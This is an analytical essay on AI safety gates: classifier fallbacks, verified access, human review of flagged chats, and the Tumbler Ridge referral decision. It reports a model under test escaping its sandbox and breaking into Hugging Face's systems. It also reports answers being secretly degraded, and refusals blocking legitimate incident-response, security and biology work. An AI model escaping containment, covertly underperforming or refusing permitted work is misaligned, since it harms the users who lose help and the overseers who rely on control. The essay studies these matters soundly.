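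The effect on total fallbacks depends on what people use a product for. If biology caused half of the fallbacks in a general chatbot, cutting biology fallbacks by 85% would reduce the total by 42.5%. In a coding tool where biology caused a tenth of them, the same cut would reduce the total by only 8.5%. Programmers had to wait for Fable 5.1, which Anthropic expected to reduce cybersecurity interventions per session in its coding tool, Claude Code, by about 60%.

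Fallbacks can become rarer because the classifier gets better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones, because the operator permits something it used to block, or because the classifier misses more dangerous requests. Part of the improvement in cybersecurity came from Anthropic's decision to let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. In biology, the company checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. Its announcement gives no miss rate for either the old or the new classifier, so outsiders can't tell whether the 85% reduction made the model less safe.

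Anthropic has also described the 85% figure in two ways. The August announcement applies it to all biology-related fallbacks, while *Made with Fable 5.1* applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The second claim is narrower and gives little information about researchers, whose work remained blocked.

These changes also had a commercial motive. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between models, as saying that customers wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions.

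### Weakening answers without telling the user

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard that users couldn't see. If a request appeared to be about developing leading language models, such as building the infrastructure to train one, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic made the answer worse. The system card, a document about the model's safety, listed three ways of doing this: altering the prompt, adjusting the model's hidden states, and using a slightly retrained version of the model.

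Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026) describes the reaction in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the restriction "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the view that companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own AI research while hindering everyone else's.

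Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, argued against secrecy in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Lambert found the visible blocks frustrating but consistent, and asked why Anthropic hadn't simply used a classifier to downgrade AI research requests too. Lambert considered a model itself misaligned if it becomes less intelligent without the user being told.

Anthropic ended the secrecy on the evening of June 10, a day after launch. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that developers would receive a reason. It also warned that false positives might increase while it refined the classifiers. The software developer Simon Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop this category of restriction.

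Anthropic justified the restriction by arguing that Fable 5 could speed up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but it worried most about people willing to break them. This explains why it wanted a technical barrier, but not why the barrier had to be secret. The best argument for secrecy is that a visible block shows an attacker which message to reword. Claude's self-assessment is a poor real-time gate for the same reason.

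That is a real advantage, but secret weakening does harm that the 0.03% figure doesn't measure. Users who get a poor answer can't tell whether the model failed or the gate intervened, so everyone working near the restricted subject has reason to distrust the model. A researcher comparing models could unknowingly publish a false result. Secrecy also hides the gate's mistakes from its operator, because people can't report a false alarm they don't know about. An operator that wants to avoid teaching attackers can monitor accounts in the background and act later, as Anthropic does with its nightly reviews, without giving anyone a deliberately bad answer.

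### OpenAI's rerouting

OpenAI had faced a similar problem four months earlier, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming agents, in February 2026. It treated the model as its first with high capability in cybersecurity. A quick classifier picked out text about cybersecurity, and a second model then reasoned about whether the prompt or response was risky. The system sent some high-risk traffic to a less capable model, GPT-5.2.

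OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports how the second model did on a deliberately difficult test, labelled by security experts.

| Text judged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| User prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Model responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

For every ten correct flags, the monitor raised about 17 false alarms on prompts and 31 on responses. OpenAI accepted this to catch more dangerous requests, although the monitor still missed more than a fifth of the risky prompts. The test consisted of borderline cases and earlier failures, so these figures don't predict precision on ordinary traffic. But they give outsiders a measure of both false alarms and misses, which Anthropic's biology announcement does not.

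The rerouting was at first invisible to some users. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a paying customer wrote that the model had become slower and felt different. The customer found in their own logs that GPT-5.2 was answering. OpenAI said in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* that it planned to notify people, so unlike Anthropic, it doesn't seem to have wanted to keep the rerouting secret permanently. By April, users got a notice and could report mistakes, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026).

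For GPT-5.6, OpenAI replaced the automatic switch with a delay. According to an OpenAI help page, a flagged request waits while another automated check runs, and the user then gets either the response or a message that the system can't show it. During the wait, the user can retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model. OpenAI promises that this control won't switch models without telling the user.

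Delaying one request because of a false alarm does little harm, but the harm grows when the gate delays requests across a whole account. After many requests that look risky, the checks can temporarily run on everything the user sends to the stronger GPT-5.6 models, including requests that have nothing to do with security or biology. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns developers that the company may suspend their access to its most capable cybersecurity models, and that a customer who doesn't give each end user a separate identifier may lose access for the entire organisation. Customers have to contact support to regain access before the seven-day period ends. If a false alarm suspends a whole organisation, c in the earlier calculation would include the losses of colleagues who had sent nothing suspicious.

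### Getting verified

Both companies offer verified access to people whose work the gates interrupt. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone fixing the code or someone planning to break into it.

OpenAI split this programme into two tiers in August. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards adapted to their work, and Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes the Blue tier more bluntly, as GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cybersecurity guardrails.

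As of November, vetted organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version of Fable 5.2, through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 75.3% for Mythos and 74.6% for Fable on a test of scientific work by agents. Verification therefore makes little difference on that test, though it matters far more to people whose whole field the gate covers.

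Verification also takes time and money. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* lists an eligible paid plan, stronger account security and a physical security key as requirements for individuals. The key makes sense because a stolen account is worth more to an attacker if it has trusted access. Organisations have to go through a separate process. In September, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, so equally careful defenders in other countries had to wait. Proof of identity doesn't prove good intentions, so OpenAI keeps monitoring approved users and can remove them.

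### What defenders and biologists object to

Security professionals complain most about gates that interrupt defensive work. In *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model*, Vaughan lists tasks that set off OpenAI's warnings even though they aren't attacks: reviewing how a program stores its passwords and keys, assessing a known flaw in a software component, and writing a tool that feeds a program random input to find bugs.

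In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) argues that the resulting delays favour attackers. Bianco, who works at the security group Cisco Talos, cites an incident in July, when an OpenAI model under test escaped its isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual commercial model refused to help investigate, and the company lost time switching to an open model, GLM-5.2. Attackers can avoid such refusals by using an open model from the start.

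Anthropic's published policy lists incident response as benign, so refusing to help with it is a mistake under that policy. OpenAI lists it among the tasks that Daybreak Blue supports. These points answer the objection only if the classifier follows the policy or the defenders obtained approval before the emergency. Bianco advises security teams to record how often their models refuse and to keep another model ready.

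The argument about attackers depends on how far the gated models are ahead of open ones. Bianco thinks open models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, while Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model. If Bianco is right, gates prevent little harm, because attackers can get similar help elsewhere. But defenders can too, so a false alarm does them little harm outside an emergency. If Anthropic is right, gates prevent more harm, but false alarms also hurt defenders more, and verified access becomes much more important.

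Biologists have a stronger complaint about coverage, because Fable still blocks professional research in their field. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, mocked the launch restrictions as a refusal to help with cancer research. The loss could be considerable, since Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 helped its own protein designers speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and Fable 5 users got none of that help.

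Anthropic replies that useful and dangerous biology often look alike. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic parts of snake venom, and making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen. The company thinks a mistake could be catastrophic and offers scientists other help in the meantime. *Expanding support for scientists* describes up to $50,000 in credits per project, but biologists and chemists can spend them only on Opus models. Anthropic also arranged with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos, and the first participants had just enrolled in August.

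How much a biologist loses depends on the fallback model, which keeps improving. In Anthropic's test of designing new proteins, Mythos 5.2 scores 85.1% and Opus 5.5 scores 82.6% without its safeguards. A biologist would lose little by falling back to a model that good, but the fallback would also prevent little harm unless that model had a strong gate of its own. A better fallback model lowers f and raises r in the earlier calculation, so the case for fallback can weaken even as users complain less.

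### Figures that would show whether the trade is worth it

An operator could show how much harm false alarms do by publishing the fallback rate by occupation and type of work instead of an average over all sessions. It could then have both models answer a sample of harmless flagged requests and ask experts how much worse the weaker model's answers are. That would give separate estimates of f for a nurse, a programmer and a virologist. Running harmful requests through the fallback model, with its own safeguards on, would give an estimate of r. For verified access, the useful figures are the waiting time, the share of applicants approved, and the share of false alarms that affect people who could never qualify.

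The August rewrite allows a direct test because it shows which requests the larger safety margin had been catching. Suppose the new classifier lets through a million biology requests that the old one would have sent to a weaker model. Under the invented values from the start of this section, letting them through avoids a loss of 1,000,000 to users and adds an expected loss of 800 for each harmful request. The change is worthwhile if fewer than 1,250 of them (one in 800) are harmful.

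Anthropic could run both classifiers on the same traffic and have biologists check a random sample of requests that only the old one flags. At the break-even rate, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 12 harmful requests. Finding none would be good evidence that the launch margin was too wide, and finding 50 would suggest that the company had narrowed it too far.

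## Whether sending flagged cases to people improves decisions

Refusal and fallback are automatic, but an operator can also send a flagged case to a person if someone has time to read it.

### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day and its gate flags 0.05% of them, or 50,000. At three minutes each, reading them takes 2,500 hours a day, which requires about 310 people working eight-hour shifts without breaks. If the gate flags 1%, the service needs about 6,250 people. Giving everyone two days off a week raises these numbers to about 440 and 8,750.

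Even that isn't enough for quick decisions, because flags arrive irregularly and a fully occupied team can't catch up after a busy hour. For one reviewer, if cases arrive at random and vary widely in length, a standard formula from queueing theory gives

average wait = s · ρ / (1 − ρ)

where s is the average review time and ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that cases take up. With s = 3 minutes, the average wait is 12 minutes at 80% and 57 minutes at 95%. A large team sharing one queue responds faster, but its waits also grow steeply near full load.

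A chatbot normally starts answering within seconds, so three minutes is a long delay even when there is no queue. For this reason, people rarely review chats live. OpenAI's extra check on flagged requests, for instance, is automated. People mostly review accounts afterwards, and companies struggle to staff even that. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that had to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and couldn't keep up.

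An account's history can reveal misuse that one prompt doesn't, but a simple count of flags can mislead. Suppose a gate wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations and a user has 20 of them. If the false alarms were independent, the chance of five or more would be about one in 700,000, so five flags would be strong evidence of misuse. But a virologist's conversations may trigger the same mistake repeatedly. A rule that only counts flags will then treat the virologist as a serious offender, but a person who reads the account can notice the repeated mistake.

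Companies use both approaches. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organisation that keeps sending high-risk requests to GPT-5 gets errors and a warning email, then loses access if it continues past a set period, usually seven days. For its cybersecurity models, OpenAI suspends individual end users only after human review and warnings.

A model can also do the first reading, as Claude's self-assessment does when it gives conversations a priority for review. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a much larger search, in which Anthropic had a model screen all 133 million chats and flag 1,197. Reading all the chats at three minutes each would have taken one person more than 3,000 working years. Staff read 62 chats, plus 30 chosen at random. The random sample is too small to show much about what the model missed, because even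 if all 30 chats were harmless, up to about 10% of the chats they were drawn from could still be harmful.

### An AI score that decides how many people look

The best field evidence on dividing work between a model and people comes from medicine, where follow-up shows who was right. Google DeepMind (2023) introduced CoDoC, a learning-to-defer system for medical diagnosis that needs only the model's confidence scores, the clinicians' opinions and the true diagnoses. Compared with the usual procedure of two readers and arbitration, it reduced false positives on British breast-screening data by 25% without missing more cancers, and clinicians' workload by 66%.

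CoDoC's test used opinions that clinicians had already recorded. No clinician decided a case knowing that a model had declined it, so the result rests on the assumption that clinicians would make the same decisions when working with the system.

The Swedish MASAI trial compared two ways of reading scans in 105,934 women. In the AI group, each scan received a score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that scans scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two. In the other group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

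*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. An interval cancer is one that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening caught, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

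| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported reading was at most 20% worse. The gain in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.031), and screening detected 29% more cancers with AI.

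This is good evidence that a score can direct human attention without making screening less safe. It is weaker evidence for the routing rule, because the radiologists also used the AI to help find cancers. The trial can't separate the benefit of that help from the benefit of giving high-scoring scans a second reader. AJMC (2026) adds that the trial covered one country and one round of screening, and less experienced radiologists might get different results.

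An important difference between MASAI and a gate for a language model is that at least one radiologist read every scan in MASAI, including those with the lowest scores, whereas nobody reads the vast majority of chats. Dangerous requests are also probably far rarer in chat than cancer is in screening. Unlike tumours, users can disguise dangerous requests to get past the software, and a chatbot company may never learn what a user did with an answer.

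The need to test thresholds locally does carry over from mammography. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's mammography system at 12 British sites, where the scans differed enough from earlier data that the threshold needed resetting. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* puts the average AUROC of such systems at about 0.89, with a predicted range of 0.73 to 0.96 for a new programme. Software updates can also change the scores. A newer version of the MASAI software gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% for the older version, so an operator who kept the same rule would send different scans to a second reader.

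### When reviewers overrule a correct flag

Reviewers can also discard what the model adds. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, using the scans of 45,602 British women. They compared the original two human readers with the first reader paired with Google's AI. Pairs drawn from 22 readers then arbitrated, mostly where the two opinions differed, but at one of the two screening centres they arbitrated every case that either reader wanted to call back.

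After arbitration, the AI arrangement caught 49.2% of cancers, compared with 48.0% for two human readers. Both figures are low because the total includes cancers that emerged over the following 39 months, which may have been impossible to detect on the original scan. The arbitrators also cut needless call-backs in the AI arrangement from about 5,300 to about 1,400, based on the published percentages.

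But the arbitrators removed most of the AI's advantage on the 371 cancers that emerged later. The counts below, also calculated from the published percentages, show how many of the women with these cancers each arrangement would have called back.

| | Two human readers | One reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before arbitration | 51 | 124 |
| After arbitration | 21 | 31 |

The AI arrangement's lead fell from 73 women to 10. Not all of those 73 would have benefited, since further tests might have found nothing at that stage.

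Warren and colleagues reviewed the cases of 93 women with cancer whom the arbitrators had not called back, although the AI had recommended it. The researchers knew the cancer's location in 84 cases. In 36 cases, the AI had marked the wrong place, so the arbitrators had good reason to reject its evidence even though the woman had cancer. In 24 cases, the AI had marked only the cancer, and the arbitrators still overruled it. The arbitrators were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of all the cases they arbitrated in the AI arrangement.

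The deferral rule in Chow's tradition compares the model's error rate with h, the person's error rate. People may distrust a correct flag or accept a mistaken one, and Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, in *Calibrating Reliance*, treat both errors as common among clinicians who get a second opinion from AI. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of clinicians working with a language model on diagnoses, concludes that poor collaboration may limit the use of AI in diagnosis more than the models' accuracy does. These papers suggest that h should be measured on cases where the person sees the flag.

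An operator can change what reviewers see and what standard they apply. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the human readers first decided without seeing the AI's output. If they cleared a woman whom the AI had flagged for recall, two or three senior readers reviewed the scan again with the AI's marks visible, and were told to call her back even for subtle changes.

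Chat reviewers could do the same, giving one verdict before they see the gate's score and a second with the flagged passage highlighted. This would take longer, but it would show how often the score changes a decision and whether the change improves it.

A system can also combine the person's judgement with the model's instead of letting the person overrule the model. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* tested this on past scans. Radiologists working alone had an AUROC of 0.830, which rose to 0.884 when the system combined their decisions with the AI's in uncertain cases. A harm gate could do the equivalent by blocking a request if either the person or the model considers it dangerous, but this would cause more false alarms.

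### Approving an agent's actions

With agents, the reviewer is often the user. A coding agent may ask the user for permission before it runs a command, deletes a file or sends data. OpenAI advises developers of cybersecurity agents to check every proposed action against the approved scope, deny unauthorised actions and pause only ambiguous or high-risk ones for human approval.

The reason to send people only flagged cases is *approval fatigue*, in which a person who has approved hundreds of harmless actions stops reading the requests. Suppose a programmer's agent runs 2,000 commands a day, and one in 10,000 is dangerous. If the agent asks about every command, reading each request for five seconds takes 2.8 hours a day, and few people would stay alert when a dangerous command appears only about once every five days.

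Now suppose the agent asks only about the 2% of its 2,000 daily commands that look riskiest, and these 40 include 90% of the dangerous ones. If the programmer reads the 40 requests carefully and stops 80% of the dangerous commands among them, that stops 72% of all dangerous commands. Asking about every command is better only if the programmer would stop more than 72% of the dangerous ones while reading 2,000 requests a day.

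These are invented figures, and the comparison depends on how quickly people's attention declines. An operator could measure this by occasionally inserting a request that looks dangerous but can't do any damage, then recording whether users approve it. Limits such as blocking access to files outside the project also help because they still work when the user approves everything.

### The account linked to the Tumbler Ridge shooting

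On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, two at home and six at the secondary school. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government in a letter that an automated system had detected the account and people had then reviewed it. The reviewers had to decide whether the account broke the company's rules and whether to tell the police.

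The gate had therefore flagged the account and people had reviewed it, but they disagreed about what to do next. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees discussed contacting the police and that management decided against it. OpenAI said the account didn't meet its threshold for a referral.

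The company has described that threshold in two ways. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, quotes it as a "credible or imminent plan" for serious physical harm, while O'Leary's letter refers to "credible and imminent planning". A plan can be credible without being imminent, and this attack came about eight months after the ban. Reviewers who require both conditions would reject many accounts that they would refer if either were enough.

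Banning the account didn't end the shooter's use of ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but the company discovered a second account only after the shooter's name became public. The journalist Mark Follman later reviewed much of the chat history for the magazine *Mother Jones*. Vennavally-Rao (2026) reports in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* that Follman asked the company whether its systems had ever flagged the second account and got no answer, so outsiders can't tell whether the later failure was in detection or in review.

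OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. Reviewers no longer require a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before they consider the case an imminent risk, and experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. O'Leary writes that the company would refer the first account to the police if it discovered the account today.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) quotes the province's claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's national police] could have prevented the tragedy". *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company wouldn't give the province the shooter's conversations. The province also wants criminal law changed to make AI companies accountable, according to *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

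Whether a call would have prevented the attack depends on what the police could have done with the information. Let p be the chance that a user will commit serious violence, L the harm, e the chance that a referral prevents it and c the harm done by the referral itself. A referral is worthwhile when

p · e · L > c

If the violence would be 10,000 times as bad as a referral and the police could prevent it half the time, the company should refer anyone with more than a 0.02% chance of committing it. If the police could prevent it only one time in 50, the threshold rises to 0.5%. The province's claim assumes that the police had a substantial chance of preventing the violence in this case. A court may be able to judge whether they did from evidence that isn't public.

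In another case, a referral did lead to an arrest. In March 2026, a man in Florida repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and described where he would wait for her. OpenAI reviewed the conversations and told the FBI. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that the man pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. He had named a target, a method and a deadline, so the case would probably have met the stricter threshold too, and it gives little information about the less explicit cases that the new criteria cover.

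### The privacy objection

Looser criteria mean employees will read more private conversations and report more people who weren't going to hurt anyone. O'Leary acknowledges the conflict between protecting users' privacy and protecting the public. People tell chatbots about anger, violent fiction and thoughts of suicide, and they may stop if they think a stranger will read what they write. A police visit can also be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

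This objection is stronger because serious violence is rare. Suppose a service has 500 million users, 50 of whom are planning an attack. If its reviewers refer 40 of those 50 and wrongly refer one in 100,000 of the others, they refer about 5,000 people who are no threat. Suppose looser criteria catch five more attackers but raise the rate of wrong referrals to one in 20,000. The reviewers then refer another 20,000 innocent people, or 4,000 for each additional attacker. With e at 50%, the looser criteria are worthwhile only if an attack is more than 8,000 times as bad as a wrong referral.

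OpenAI's actual numbers are much smaller. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports the company's count for July to September and notes that OpenAI gave no baseline for comparison. If the total is close to 200, wrong referrals can't number in the thousands. But the total doesn't show how often the police found a real threat or how many conversations employees read to find those cases, and reading them is also a loss of privacy. OpenAI plans to start publishing regular reports in early 2027. Including both figures in those reports would let people judge the looser criteria by their results.

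Companies could avoid some of the intrusion by having reviewers read the flagged passages first and open the rest of an account only if those passages justify it, and by having a second person check each referral before it leaves the company. Privacy and accuracy would still conflict, because a reviewer who sees less of an account may miss the context that makes a threat credible or shows that it is fiction.

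### Rules for escalation

The number of cases sent to human reviewers should depend on how many they can read. At three minutes per case, 100 reviewers can read at most 16,000 cases a day. If the team plans for an 80% load to keep waits short, it can read 12,800, about a quarter of the 50,000 flags in the earlier example. The operator should therefore set the threshold for human review so that about 12,800 cases a day exceed it, and leave the rest to automatic decisions, because sending all 50,000 to reviewers would create a backlog.

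Choosing the cases by their probability of being harmful would waste much of that time, because a common but minor violation can have a very high score. It is better to rank them by the expected harm that each minute of review could prevent:

priority = p · e · L / t

where p, e and L have the same meanings as before, except that e now covers whatever action the reviewer can take, and t is the review time in minutes. The table uses invented values and assumes that e is the same for every case, so it leaves e out.

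| Flag | Chance that it is serious | Harm if serious | Minutes | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive language | 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Possible fraud | 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Possible threat to life | 2% | 5,000 | 20 | 5 |
| Possible weapons work | 0.5% | 10,000 | 5 | 10 |

Ranking these cases by probability reverses their order. A reviewer with 25 minutes should read the two least probable cases and leave the others to automatic rules.

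The value of e matters most when an automatic action is available. If a gate can block a weapons request, a reviewer adds little by confirming an obvious block and helps more with requests near the threshold, where the gate is most likely to be wrong. But no automatic rule should report someone to the police, so a person needs to review a credible threat to life even if the score is very high.

The operator also needs a default for when no reviewer is free. For cybersecurity agents, OpenAI advises developers to "fail closed when review is unavailable", meaning that the action doesn't go ahead. This is sensible for deleting data or attacking a system, because a delay does less harm than a mistake that nobody can undo. Failing closed also removes one incentive for attackers to send thousands of borderline requests, because the requests won't go through unreviewed when the reviewers fall behind.

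Failing closed, which means giving no answer until a reviewer decides, is a bad default when someone asks about an overdose, since no answer may be the most harmful outcome. A limited response with emergency advice would be safer in the meantime. For possible threats to life, an operator should keep some reviewers on call and set a deadline after which a senior person must decide. It also needs written criteria for referrals before a case arrives, so that a dozen employees don't have to agree on the standard while deciding the case.

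The team should spend part of its time checking the automatic decisions. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes safety evaluations in which models grade Claude's responses and people check the grades for accuracy. This checking can help more than correcting individual flags, because finding one systematic mistake in a grader can improve thousands of later decisions.

### The missing trial

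MASAI compared complete procedures on real patients, and language models need a similar trial. An operator could randomly assign flagged requests to three groups. In the first group, the gate would decide alone. In the second, reviewers would decide without seeing the gate's score. In the third, reviewers would decide after seeing the score and the flagged passage. Experts who didn't know each request's group would then judge every decision, using the full account history.

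Suppose the gate alone is wrong in 10% of flagged cases and reviewers are wrong in 8%. Detecting that difference with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 3,200 cases per group. At three minutes per case, the two groups with reviewers would need 320 hours of work, or 40 people for one day. If two of the experts each spent 15 minutes on every one of the 9,600 cases, their work would take 4,800 hours, which a large company could still afford.

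The operator should record whether reviewers become less accurate during a shift and how long cases wait, since a small gain in accuracy may not justify a long delay. It should also exclude possible threats to life from the trial, because assigning those to a group without human review would be unethical. For agents, the trial could randomly vary how often users have to approve an action and insert harmless test commands among the approval requests.
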